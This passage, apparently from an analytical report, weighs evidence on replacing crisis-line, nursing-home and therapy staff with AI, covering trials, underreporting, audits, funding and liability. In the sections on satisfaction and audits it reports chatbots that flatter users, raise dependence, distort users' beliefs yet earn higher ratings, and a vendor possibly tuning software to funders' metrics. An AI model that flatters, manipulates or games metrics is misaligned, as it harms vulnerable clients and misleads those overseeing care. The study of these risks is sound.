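Software can also make a loss of staff more dangerous by hiding it. Danish hospitals knew they were short of nurses, so they moved less urgent patients elsewhere and postponed new technology that would have taken up staff time. Some older people left their nursing homes for other kinds of care. If a home's monitoring system reports no problems, managers and families have no reason to take such precautions. Software errors can also affect many people at once, as when Arkansas's algorithm miscoded cerebral palsy.

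Full replacement would remove all care workers, while the American homes in these studies lost about 3% of frontline hours and the Danish homes lost 10% of their nurses. Managers may cut the least useful hours first. Each further cut would then do more harm than the last, and these studies would understate the harm from a large cut.

The percentages should not be applied to crisis lines or social work, where clients are much less likely to die in a given year. The contrast between Danish hospitals and nursing homes is more useful there, because it suggests that losing staff is most dangerous when nobody else can catch a mistake. A social worker can correct an AI-written case note, but someone who calls an AI crisis line at night may have no one else to talk to. The American buyouts did most harm to lower-risk patients, which is a reason for caution about automating first contact. A service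 that keeps its staff for high-risk clients and gives everyone else software could similarly harm the people it considers safe.

### What a direct test would look like

A payer such as Medicare could run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new service is worse than the old one by more than a stated margin. Nursing homes would be randomly assigned to one of three groups: the usual staff, the usual staff with software, or fewer staff with software. Comparing the first two groups would measure the effect of adding software, and comparing the last two would measure the effect of cutting staff. Without the second group, the software's benefits could offset the harm from the staff cuts, and nobody would learn that keeping the usual staff and adding software would have been better.

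The researchers would need to fix the margin and the software version in advance, and count deaths, hospital admissions, falls and pressure sores without relying on the vendor's records. They should also follow people who leave a home, because a home that discharges its sickest residents will appear to have fewer deaths. An independent committee should be able to stop the trial early if residents come to harm.

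Such a trial would need roughly 6,500 patients per group to rule out an 11% rise in deaths, if one in six patients dies within the study period. It would need considerably more to account for similarities between patients in the same home. That is still feasible, since private equity homes alone were admitting about 100,000 Medicare patients a year by 2015.

A payer that has already decided to introduce the software everywhere could still introduce it to homes in a random order. The homes still waiting would then serve as the comparison group, at little extra cost.

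## Why can a loss of quality go unnoticed?

If a provider replaces staff with software without running a trial, it has to judge the result from the records it already keeps. Those records may not change much even when care gets much worse.

### Providers count speed and volume

The official statistics on the 988 line show how many people get an answer and how quickly, but not how well counsellors handle the conversation. Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026) reports that callers had better outcomes when counsellors were supportive and worked through problems with them. Staff shortages could already be lowering the quality of these conversations without anyone knowing. The researchers who surveyed the centres say this still needs study, according to AJMC.

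*As 988 transformed crisis care, counselors balanced new rules with professional judgment* (Schoenherr, 2026) describes a Washington University in St. Louis study of what happened when the 988 crisis line brought in new performance metrics. The study drew on interviews with seven managers and 21 counsellors in Missouri. Counsellors sometimes stayed on a call beyond the recommended limit, or changed the standard safety plan (a list of warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact that counsellor and caller draw up together) because it didn't suit the caller. Morale held up well where managers were open about the metrics.

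Counsellors sometimes gave what they saw as better care by letting calls run past the time limit. A colleague who ended every call on time would have looked more efficient. The interviews cannot establish how often this happened or whether callers did better as a result. Software might avoid this problem, because it would not need a time limit to cope with staff shortages. But a vendor could still tune its product to whatever the funder measures, and there would be no counsellor to use her own judgement instead.

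*Implementation of Safety Planning at 988 Crisis Centers in Missouri* (Shields, Adams and colleagues, 2025), a companion study by the same team, notes that Missouri is a recognised national leader in answering calls quickly. Most of the staff interviewed praised their centres. But one complained that management by performance indicators made the work feel like a car insurance call centre, and another said that some supervisors had approved of telling callers about time limits. Neither complaint would have shown up in Missouri's answer rates.

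### Many clients do not complain

A child who gets bad advice from a crisis line would normally need an adult to complain on their behalf. Counsellors in Missouri have to involve a trusted adult when a caller is a minor, but one counsellor told Shields and colleagues that this adult is often part of the problem. Other callers fear the police or a forced stay in hospital, and some suddenly insist that they are fine when a counsellor asks whether they have the means to kill themselves. A clumsy question from a chatbot could have the same effect, and the client would then seem to feel better by the end of the transcript.

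People with dementia may forget what went wrong, and other clients may not realise they got bad advice. For example, professionals in the field, rather than ordinary users, drew attention to Tessa's diet advice.

### People who give up leave little trace

The 988 line counts a call only once the caller has chosen a service from the menu, so the answer rate leaves out anyone who hangs up before then. Of the 460,264 calls counted in September 2025, about 46,000 ended before a counsellor answered. GAO reports that some of these callers may have changed their minds or lost the connection, but the line's figures don't separate them from those who gave up in despair.

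Replacing staff with AI could make a loss of quality harder to see. Suppose 1,000 people text a crisis line. With human staff, 100 give up while waiting and 900 have a conversation. With AI, all 1,000 get an instant reply, but 200 leave when they realise it came from a machine. The answer rate rises from 90% to 100%, while the number of people who have a conversation falls from 900 to 800.

### Harm appears later, in another agency's data

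Crisis counsellors seldom learn what happened to a caller. One counsellor in Missouri, who had taken fatal and near-fatal calls, felt lucky to know how they ended, because "most times that doesn't happen". A death would appear in a coroner's records, which the crisis line may never see.

Nursing homes are in closer touch with their residents, but their records are unreliable too. American homes report residents' serious falls to the government, which uses the reports to calculate the fall rates on its public comparison website, Care Compare. According to LTCCC (2026), an advocacy group for nursing home residents, the health department's inspector general checked these reports against Medicare's hospital claims. Investigators searched the claims for falls with major injury between July 2022 and June 2023, kept the cases where the patient had left a nursing home that day or the day before,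 and then looked for the fall in the home's own assessments.

Nursing homes failed to report 43% of 42,864 falls with major injury, according to HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury*. Homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report a fall, so a low rate probably reflected poor reporting rather than good care. Even homes with the top five-star rating left out nearly half of their falls, according to LTCCC (2025). The Washington Times (2025) describes one five-star home that reported only three of its serious falls. Its published fall rate was 1.3%, well below the national average of 3.4%.

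Underreporting has been found in both nursing homes and home care. In *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*, Sanghavi and Chen (2023) examined how nursing homes report falls and pressure ulcers, and describe the homes' data as substantially underreported. Home health agencies failed to report more than half of serious falls, according to HHS OIG's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls*.

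None of this involved AI, but the same underreporting could easily hide the effect of replacing staff with it. Imagine a home with 100 residents that has six serious falls a year and reports them all. After it cuts staff, falls rise to ten, but the remaining workers are so busy that they report only four. The published rate improves from 6% to 4%. A sensor that logged every fall would prevent this, but a home that installed one might look worse than homes without one. The government agreed to improve the data, but the inspector general still lists both of its recommendations as unimplemented.

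### Why a small pilot cannot show safety

Rare harm is difficult to detect even with perfect records. Suppose that a death follows 1 contact in 10,000 with human staff and 2 in 10,000 with AI. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). The number of contacts they need in each group is approximately:

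n = 7.84(p₁ + p₂)/(p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates. To meet both requirements, the true difference between the rates must be about 2.8 times its standard error, which measures how much the observed difference would vary by chance. Squaring 2.8 gives 7.84. For rare events, the squared standard error is roughly (p₁ + p₂)/n, and rearranging gives the formula.

With these death rates, n is 7.84 × 0.0003 ÷ 0.0001², or about 235,000 contacts in each group. Researchers would expect about 24 deaths in the human group and 47 in the AI group. More common problems need far fewer contacts:

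| What doubles | With staff | With AI | Contacts needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | about 235,000 |
| Dangerous advice | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | about 23,500 |
| Failure to ask about a suicidal plan | 5 in 100 | 10 in 100 | about 470 |

If 1 in 10,000 contacts with human care workers leads to a death and an AI doubles that rate, there is still a 37% chance that a pilot with 5,000 AI contacts will have no deaths. When researchers see no cases in n contacts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. A pilot of 5,000 contacts without a death is therefore compatible with a rate of 6 in 10,000, six times the human rate. Researchers can find common errors with a small pilot, and they may find a disaster if the system is very bad, but they cannot show that the system is safe.

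The 988 network's 200 or so centres each handle about 37,000 contacts a year on average. At that rate, a single centre would need almost 13 years to fill both groups, while the whole network would need a little over three weeks. Filling them would take more contacts in practice, because many people call repeatedly. The network is clearly large enough, but it has no way to find out which callers died.

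### Why satisfaction is a weak guide

Satisfaction surveys are cheap and quick, but people judge the same words differently depending on who they think wrote them. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine experiments in which 6,282 people received AI-written replies to their own emotional situations. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when they were labelled as human-written. They found a reply less supportive if they even suspected that AI had helped the human write it.

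*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) found a similar effect with medical advice. Readers rated advice labelled as human about a quarter of a standard deviation higher for empathy and reliability than advice labelled as AI. They rated advice labelled as the joint work of a human and AI no higher than advice labelled as AI alone. A care provider that admits to using AI may therefore get lower ratings than one that hides it, even if the two give identical care.

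The size of this effect varies. *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a small study in which 84 psychology students preferred AI-written therapy transcripts until they learned who had written them. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) tested relationship advice and found no clear label effect in its first experiment. In the second, which made the labels more prominent, advice labelled as human scored 3.91 out of 5 for quality, and advice labelled as AI scored 3.60. Readers preferred the AI-written advice whichever label it carried.

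People may also avoid a service they would rate highly. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies in which participants chose between a human's reply and an AI's. Participants mostly chose the human, but gave the AI's replies higher ratings when they did choose them. A survey of people who still use a service would miss the callers who had given up on it, just as it would miss people who had returned their AI companions.

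More seriously, clients can like a service because of its faults. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, about half of whom discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI. Those who talked to a flattering version rated its replies 9% higher than the others did, but were 10% less willing to repair the conflict. Similarly, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with Anthropic's Claude that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions got more thumbs-up than average. Someone in despair may likewise feel understood by a chatbot that agrees their situation is hopeless.

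### Who can read the logs

The provider or its vendor normally holds the conversations, so independent researchers often have to simulate clients instead. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes 810 conversations between nine chatbots and simulated users with 30 profiles. Such tests can reveal a model's weaknesses, but the results may not apply to a care provider's service, because the provider may have added its own instructions and safety filters to the model, and its real clients may write quite differently.

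Services staffed by people can be just as secretive. Trans Lifeline's highly critical report *The Problem With 988* (2024) accuses the 988 crisis line of evading requests for public data.

### Could AI care be easier to audit?

Replacing people with software could make bad care easier to find, because software can store every exchange, while a careworker's visit may leave only a short note. *Increased Practice Simulations and Feedback Results in Stronger 988 Counselor Performance* (2025), a brief from ReflexAI, which sells training software, reports that staff at 988 centres can review only a small share of contacts by hand. An auditor could search millions of AI conversations for a rare mistake, then give the same messages to a corrected version of the software to see whether it repeats the mistake, which can't be done with a human counsellor.

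On crisis lines, though, this advantage comes from recording the conversation, and a centre can record its human counsellors too. *Inside Centerstone's strategy to manage high-acuity 988 calls*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that Centerstone, which answers 988 calls, already uses software that monitors its counsellors' calls and checks, for example, how soon they ask about risk. The advantage is greater where human care normally leaves no recording, as with a social worker's home visit.

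Slingshot AI has audited real conversations with its mental health chatbot, Ash. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a random sample of 20,000 conversations from September and December 2025. An AI model flagged 800 that might involve suicide or self-harm. Ash's safety filter had already caught 456 of these, so clinicians read the other 344. They confirmed a risk in 80 that the filter had missed, though Ash had still offered crisis resources in 77 of them.

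The paper reports the three failures as 0.38% of the 800 flagged conversations, but many of the 800 were false alarms or cases the filter had caught. Among the 80 confirmed cases that the filter missed, the failure rate was 3.75%, ten times as high. Clinicians also read 600 conversations chosen at random. Six of them involved suicide or self-harm, and Ash offered resources in all six. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because a system that offered resources only 54% of the time would still have about a 2.5% chance of offering them in all six.

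One of the three failures also shows the limits of a log. The user thanked Ash and said the urge to self-harm had gone. Ash may have helped, but it gave the same user crisis resources three days later, so the relief may not have lasted.

A full audit would need three things that providers rarely combine:

- **Access.** Independent auditors would need every conversation, including those that clients abandoned, and a record of which software version and safety filter were running at the time.
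- **Sampling.** Clinicians would have to read a large random sample as well as the conversations that software flags, because the software may miss a whole type of danger.
- **Outcome linkage.** Someone would have to match clients to hospital and death records, as the inspector general did with falls.

Ash's audit partly had the first two, although four of the paper's six authors worked for the company. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations, but they could see only one conversation at a time and often couldn't see what the user did next. Neither audit linked users to hospital or death records, and no AI care provider appears to have published one that does.

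Linking records is especially difficult for crisis lines, because many callers want to stay anonymous and some might not call if they thought someone would trace them. A public health agency could match the phone numbers of callers who consent and give the crisis line only the totals, though people who consent may differ from those who don't. ProtoCall, which runs a 988 line, used an easier method in its trial of software that scores every recorded call. According to the trial registration reproduced by Syfrah (2024), callers answer a survey about their distress at the end of the call. The counsellor conducts it, so a caller who still feels suicidal would have to say so to the person who has just tried to help.

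## Is a worse service better than no service?

The usual defence of cheap AI care is that it serves people who would otherwise get nothing. Jessica Grose, whose New York Times essay is excerpted in NYU IPK's *Human Interaction Is Now a Luxury Good*, often hears the phrase "better than nothing" when reporting on education and therapy. The argument has four steps:

1. Many people who need care get none.
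2. AI can reach them.
3. Imperfect help is better than none.
4. Withholding AI therefore harms them.

An opinion piece, The Star's *When AI therapy helps* (2025), argues for the first three. Therapists are often booked up for months, while an app is cheap and available at any hour. A blog post, AI in Society's *Is AI Better Than Nothing?* (2024), adds the fourth. It compares AI counselling for students to a drug that works so well that researchers stop the trial early because withholding it would be wrong. In *Growing Ethical Concerns Surround AI Therapy Chatbots*, Amitabha Palmer, an ethicist at MD Anderson Cancer Center, doesn't think these tools are better than in-person therapy, but says they may overcome barriers to getting help.

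### Who gets no care, and why

The first step is clearly true. In England, only about half of people with common mental health problems receive treatment, mostly medication, according to the Centre for Mental Health's *Unequal benefits, unequal harms* (2026). *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 23% of people with depression in rich countries, and 8% in poorer ones, get minimally adequate treatment.

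A shortage of staff is only one reason people go without treatment. By another estimate, 58% of people with clinical-level problems never seek professional help. Some want to deal with the problem alone, some feel too busy, and some don't think they need treatment. An app will do little for that last group, but it may suit people who would rather not face a therapist, since people are more willing to express sadness when they believe they are talking to a computer.

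People also have to keep using an AI service for it to help them. When Kuta and colleagues tested a therapy app for three weeks, only 17 of its 44 users completed all nine sessions, although all 44 had volunteered for the study. But in a larger trial with students, 61% were still engaged after 12 weeks, according to ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes*.

### Chatbots against waiting lists

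The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot built at Dartmouth College. VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) reports that no earlier generative AI chatbot for mental health had helped patients in a published trial. Therabot's trial had 210 participants, according to *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026). Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that depression, anxiety and disordered eating fell more among people who used Therabot than among those on a waiting list. Symptoms fell by 51% among Therabot users with depression. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), the researcher Nicholas Jacobson calls the results comparable to those of "gold-standard cognitive therapy".

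The trial could not show how the chatbot compares with a therapist, because nobody in it saw one. Suppose depression scores fall by 2 points for people on a waiting list, 6 with a chatbot and 9 with a therapist. A trial that includes only the waiting list and the chatbot would show a benefit of 4 points, but not that a therapist would have added another 3. A waiting list can also make a chatbot look better than it is if people on the list stop looking for other help because they expect treatment soon.

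The 51% figure also includes any improvement that would have happened without Therabot. People often join a trial when they feel especially bad, and many then recover somewhat on their own. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 90 anxious young adults to a chatbot, trained student counsellors or nothing. Anxiety fell significantly in the chatbot and counsellor groups, but not significantly more than in the group that received nothing. The chatbot used GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, and a trial with 30 people in each group could easily miss a moderate benefit.

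In The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025), the psychiatrist John Torous suggested that an ordinary chatbot, or even a game of Tetris, might have helped Therabot's users just as much. Kuta and colleagues compared their own therapy app with ordinary ChatGPT and with no treatment in a pilot with 147 people. Both chatbots beat no treatment by nearly half a standard deviation on one depression scale, but neither had a significant effect on a second depression scale or on anxiety. The therapy app was no better than ChatGPT on any measure. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of trials with students, also found no reliable benefit for depression from AI chatbots over other conversational programs, though it had only two such comparisons.

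Many people without a therapist can already talk to a general-purpose chatbot for free. An institution that buys a specialized chatbot to fill a gap in care should therefore show that it does more good than the free one, not just more than no service.

Taken together, the trials suggest a small benefit for depression. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 20 randomised trials of generative AI. On average, a person from the chatbot group had about a 56% chance of being less depressed than a person from the comparison group, where 50% would mean no effect. A more cautious calculation was also consistent with no benefit. The review found no significant effect on anxiety. It rated 14 of the 20 trials at high risk of bias, and few trials followed people for more than three months.

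*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found a larger benefit for depression in ten trials, but again none for anxiety. Eight of the ten tested older chatbots that choose from prepared replies. Current models are much more capable than most of those tested and may help people more, but new trials are needed to find out.

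*AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial that gave 400 pregnant women and new parents from American ethnic minorities either a maternal health chatbot or a children's book every month. After a year, the chatbot group was no less anxious or depressed than the book group. The results rule out an average benefit of more than about one point on a 27-point depression scale. People did not need to be anxious or depressed to join, so many may have had little room to improve. But an agency that gave a chatbot to all its clients would also be giving it to many people like them.

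Imperfect help is therefore probably slightly better than none for people with mild or moderate depression, for at least a few months. This evidence is too weak to support the comparison with a drug trial stopped early, because researchers stop a trial early for benefit only when the evidence is very strong.

### Chatbots against people

A few trials have compared AI with human help directly. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to an AI platform, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. On a 21-point anxiety scale, the AI group improved 2.17 points more than the therapy group and 2.15 points more than the waiting list. Among students who began with clinical anxiety, 57.9% of the AI group no longer had it at the end, compared with 14.4% of the therapy group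 and 9.8% of the waiting list.

This is the best result so far for AI, but the group therapy that the AI beat seems to have done nothing for anxiety, since it came out 0.02 points behind the waiting list. The result still matters, because some clients are offered human services that don't work, but we can't infer from it how the AI would compare with a good individual therapist.

A Swedish trial tested AI in a smaller role, giving feedback on homework in a nine-week online course for 263 socially anxious adults. Most participants received written feedback from either an AI or a therapist. Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) reports that anxiety scores fell from about 40 to 28 with AI feedback and to 26 with a therapist's, and that the source of the feedback made no measurable difference.

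The trial could have missed a real difference between AI and therapist feedback. If its six groups were equal in size, about 88 people received each kind of feedback. Assuming that scores typically vary by about 12 points from person to person, AI feedback could plausibly have been 5 or 6 points worse, more than a third of the 14-point improvement with therapists. A psychologist also read every AI reply before it was sent, though none needed changing. "We have not shown that AI can replace psychologists," said Per Carlbring, who led the study. The researchers plan a larger study to test whether the two kinds of feedback are equivalent.

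### When imperfect help does harm

A chatbot can leave someone worse off than no help at all if it convinces them they don't need a doctor, or if they stop looking for a therapist because they have something to talk to. Suppose a chatbot improves each user's depression score by 2 points, and therapy would improve it by another 8. If a share x of users give up therapy they would otherwise have had, the average effect is 2 − 8x, so the chatbot does more harm than good once more than a quarter of its users give up therapy. For people at risk of suicide, the help they miss might do a hundred times as much good as the chatbot, which would lower the threshold to 1%.

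In the trial with pregnant women and new parents, the chatbot made no significant difference to emergency visits or postnatal check-ups, so it did not seem to keep people away from clinicians. However, most participants already had a reason to see a clinician, unlike a depressed man who has been putting off a call to his doctor. Heavier users of the chatbot were more anxious, but they may have used it more because they were anxious.

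The trials are least informative about the people most at risk. Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, and the trial with student counsellors excluded people with a diagnosed mental illness or a recent suicide attempt. Neither trial recorded any harm, but they had only 134 chatbot users in total, so the rate of harm could still be about 2% even among these healthier people. According to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), a review of 119 papers listed 22 kinds of harm from mental health chatbots and found that nobody knows how often problems such as hallucination or flattery occur or how they affect users.

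These trials also had human backup. The therapy app referred users who mentioned self-harm to national helplines. In the trial with student counsellors, researchers monitored every chatbot conversation and gave all participants a hotline number. If a chatbot replaces the helpline itself, there are no helpline staff to refer those users to.

### Keeping people and giving AI the overflow

Whether AI improves a service depends heavily on whether it adds to the staff or replaces them. Suppose a crisis line's staff can answer 60% of contacts, while an AI can answer all of them. Help from staff is worth 1.0 per contact, help from the AI is worth 0.7, and an unanswered contact is worth nothing.

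| Arrangement | Answered by people | Answered by AI | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 60% | 0% | 0.60 |
| AI only | 0% | 100% | 0.70 |
| People first, AI for the overflow | 60% | 40% | 0.88 |
| The same after staff cuts | 20% | 80% | 0.76 |

If an AI is 70% as good as human staff, and the staff answer a share h of contacts, replacing them scores 0.7 and a service with only human staff scores h. Replacement is therefore better than staff alone if they answer fewer than 70% of contacts. It is never better than keeping the staff and giving the AI the contacts they can't answer, which scores h + 0.7(1 − h). At 988, counsellors answer about 90% of calls, so an AI would have to be at least 90% as good as they are before replacing them could help. The true threshold is higher, because some people who don't get an answer call back and reach someone.

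The access argument strongly supports using AI for the overflow. At the earlier costs of $25 per human contact and $1 per AI contact, adding AI to the line would raise the score from 0.60 to 0.88 for an extra $40 per 100 contacts. Reaching 0.88 by hiring alone would cost an extra $700.

If the funder later cuts staff until they answer only 20%, the score is 0.76, still well above the original 0.60. The funder could truthfully say the service has improved since AI arrived. Out of every 100 callers, 40 who used to get no answer now get the AI, but another 40 are worse off because they used to reach a person and now get the AI too.

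The average can also hide harm to the callers who most need help. Suppose 5% of callers are in immediate danger, and the AI's help is worth 0.1 to them and about 0.73 to everyone else. The AI's average is still 0.7. If it replaces all the staff, the overall score rises from 0.60 to 0.70, but the score for callers in danger falls from 0.60 to 0.10.

Good screening could reverse this. If the AI recognised four out of five callers in danger and passed them to a person, the score for callers in danger would be 0.82, even if staff could handle only 20% of contacts. That would be better for them than the original service, as long as false alarms didn't take up the staff's time and the callers didn't hang up on the AI first.

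### Does a cheap substitute reduce the money for staff?

Critics of the access argument reply that the shortage of care is partly a choice. *The Last Human Job* (2024), by the sociologist Allison Pugh, describes three kinds of rhetoric used to justify AI in this work, which are that AI is better than nothing, that it is better than humans, and that the two are better together. *The Irreducible Link* (Thomé, 2025), a review of the book, welcomes it as a challenge to the idea that AI is a necessary solution to problems that result from political and social choices. If a government could pay for more counsellors but decides not to, AI and no service are not the only options.

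A cheap substitute can also change that budget. Before the crisis line adopts AI, paying staff to answer ten more callers costs $250 and adds ten units of help, or $25 a unit. Once the AI takes the overflow, those ten callers would each get 0.7 units of help without staff. Moving them to staff then costs an extra $240 and adds only three units, or $80 a unit. A funder willing to pay up to $50 a unit would hire more staff before the AI arrived and cut them afterwards.

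That decision could be reasonable if the AI's help is worth 0.7 and the money does more good elsewhere. If the help is worth only 0.4, a person adds six units per ten contacts at $40 per unit, and the same funder should keep the staff. Overestimating the AI therefore leads the funder to make cuts it would otherwise reject.

Underfunding makes replacement look better too. In *Allison Pugh on the Bonds That Sustain Us*, an interview with Eisenberg, Pugh says that nobody sets out to automate a good relationship with a therapist, but people see connections already going badly and decide they might as well automate them. In the example, the AI alone scores 0.10 higher than staff who answer 60% of contacts, but 0.50 higher than staff who answer 20%.

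The cases described earlier had different outcomes. NEDA closed its helpline for good, Kingston Council says it spent its savings from AI note-taking on prevention, and Japanese nursing homes with robots seem to have employed more people. None of them isolates the effect of a cheap substitute on what funders will pay for staff. A better test would compare staffing budgets in regions that introduced AI for the overflow at different times. Researchers used this kind of staggered comparison to study Indiana's welfare offices.

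The reply also has limits, because even a generous government can't train thousands of counsellors by next month, and countries where 8% of people with depression get adequate treatment may not be able to afford enough of them for decades. Refusing AI to force a government to hire staff would leave people without help in the meantime, and the government might still not hire anyone. Protecting the staff budget is a better response to the risk of later cuts than leaving calls unanswered.

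### Human contact for those who can pay

Pugh spent several years on the book, interviewing around 100 people, mostly therapists, doctors and teachers, and observing their work for 300 hours. It is about what Pugh calls connective labour, the work of seeing another person and making them feel seen. Pugh fears a future in which low-income people are served by bots and wealthy people by humans.

Defenders of AI can answer that the poor already get less. Pugh's own research found that professionals who served disadvantaged people often had too little time and burned out, while those with time to build a relationship served people who could pay for it. Suppose a client scores 1.0 for always reaching a person, and better-off clients always do, while poorer clients reach one 30% of the time and score 0.30. If poorer clients get AI that scores 0.70 whenever no person is available, their score rises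 to 0.79 and the gap shrinks from 0.70 to 0.21. Even if AI replaced all their human staff, the gap would be only 0.30.

So if the AI is as good as the example assumes, two-tier care could make outcomes more equal. The objection then has to rest on something the scores leave out. Pugh argues that being seen by another person has value in itself. But Thomé also describes how poorer patients sometimes avoid doctors because they are ashamed to talk to a professional of higher status, and a machine spares them that judgement. Pugh answers that recognition from something that cannot judge you has no human value. I find this convincing for a lonely widower who wants company, but much less so for someone who wants to ask about a symptom without embarrassment.

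Leaving only the poor with AI care also carries a political risk. Better-off people who use the same crisis line or home care service as everyone else have a reason to complain when it gets worse. If they pay for human care privately instead, the service loses the users politicians are most likely to listen to. The risk is smaller if better-off people choose the AI too, and some will, for its convenience or privacy. But about three quarters of the participants in the Swedish trial expected better results from a human therapist, so many people who can afford one will probably keep paying for one.

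## Who bears the harm, and who can be held liable?

When a provider replaces staff with a cheaper but worse system, the people who benefit from the savings are mostly not the people who are harmed. Those who are harmed can sometimes sue, but they have to prove what the provider did wrong and how it harmed them, which is unusually hard in care.

### Who gains and who loses

Suppose a crisis line uses software to handle 9,000 contacts a year. As before, a contact costs $25 with staff and $1 with software, the client's loss is $40, and the internalised share is 0.2.

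| Who | Result over a year |
|---|---|
| Crisis line | Saves $216,000, bears $72,000 of the loss and is $144,000 better off |
| Vendor | Receives $9,000 in fees |
| Clients, families and other services | Bear the other $288,000 of the loss |

The crisis line keeps its gain only while its funding stays the same. If the funder pays less at the next contract, the money goes to taxpayers or donors. A vendor with no competitors could take nearly all of the gain by charging almost $17 a contact, above which the line would rather keep its staff. The table leaves out the pay that dismissed counsellors lose until they find other work. The helpline staff NEDA dismissed could file a labour complaint about their own jobs, but not a claim for what callers had lost.

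When paid care is cut, families often do the missing work unpaid. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut one woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. At $20 an hour, that would save the state almost $25,000 a year. If relatives covered all 24 missing hours, their work would be worth about $21,700 a year at the median American care wage of $17.36 an hour, or about 87% of the state's saving. A daughter who gave up a better-paid job to provide the care would lose more, and a client without relatives would go without it.

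The remaining staff may have a harder job. Suppose 20 of every 100 callers to a helpline are in serious danger, and software handles 60 of the other 80. Staff then answer 40 callers, half of them in danger, so a counsellor who takes ten calls a shift speaks to five people in danger instead of two. She may also have to deal with people whom the software has upset or misunderstood. In British councils, social workers are responsible for the AI-drafted notes they sign, and some spend hours correcting them.

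Other services have to deal with failures in care. When Danish hospitals lost nurses, more of their patients had to come back. Police and ambulance crews bear part of the harm if software sends them to people who don't need them, or sends them too late.

### Which clients are most exposed

The best-documented losses are among people who depend on public programmes. Indiana's automated system, for example, tended to remove needier people when they renewed their benefits. People who rely on such programmes usually can't buy a replacement, and federal rules can limit their right to sue.

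Some clients with dementia cannot report neglect or give evidence about it, so their claims depend on relatives and the provider's own records.

Spanish-speaking callers to 988 already have no national backup centres. DistressBench covered only English, so its scores are a poor guide to how well software would serve these callers. That is a reason to test the software in Spanish before replacing anyone, but not evidence that it would do worse.

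Frances and Pierre (2026) count at least ten lawsuits over consumer chatbots against OpenAI and Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, by the end of 2025. Four of the ten users were minors. Lawsuits are a biased sample, because a child's death is more likely to lead to one, but care providers also serve children. NEDA's helpline served them, for example, but the trial of its chatbot enrolled only women aged 18 to 30.

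### What a claimant has to prove

A negligence claimant has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them damage. A pending lawsuit against an Ohio nursing home illustrates this, though it doesn't involve AI. *Deadly neglect lawsuits and fines follow Ohio nursing home chain* (Zuckerman, 2026) reports the family's allegation that staff left Sam Frank Ray in the same position through 33 eight-hour shifts. He died from an infected pressure ulcer.

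Duty is easy to establish because the home had taken Ray in as a resident. Staff should turn an immobile person every two hours. If the allegation is true, they missed about 130 turns, which is strong evidence of a breach. Lying still is a well-known cause of pressure ulcers, and death counts as damage.

Suppose the home had replaced its rounds with a sensor that failed to raise the alarm. The home would still owe Ray a duty of care, but it could argue that relying on the sensor was reasonable. The family would ask whether the home had tested the vendor's claims and whether similar homes had kept their rounds. Because there is little settled practice for using AI in care, a court would have to rely heavily on expert witnesses.

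The family could also sue the vendor. Under strict product liability, they would have to prove that the vendor's product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the vendor was careless. This rule generally covers products and not services, so AI companies and claimants argue about whether a chatbot is a product or a service.

A public agency is harder to sue. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that a boy had no constitutional claim against a county whose social workers had left him with a violent father despite repeated reports of abuse. State law sometimes allows claims that the Constitution does not. The Arkansas clients won mainly because of how the state had adopted its algorithm. In Indiana, IBM paid damages to the state, not to families.

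### Why causation is hard to prove

Many people who contact a crisis line are already in danger, so if one dies, a defendant can argue that the person would have died anyway. OpenAI has made this kind of argument about Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents are suing the company over his suicide. According to AI Standard of Care's *Companion Chatbots*, OpenAI says that Raine had thought about suicide for years and sought advice elsewhere, and that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to consult crisis resources.

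In civil courts, a claimant normally has to show that the breach more likely than not caused the harm. Statistics alone seldom prove that. If a system doubles the risk of death, half of the people who die while using it would have died anyway. The chance that it caused any one death is therefore 50%, and the claimant needs more than 50%.

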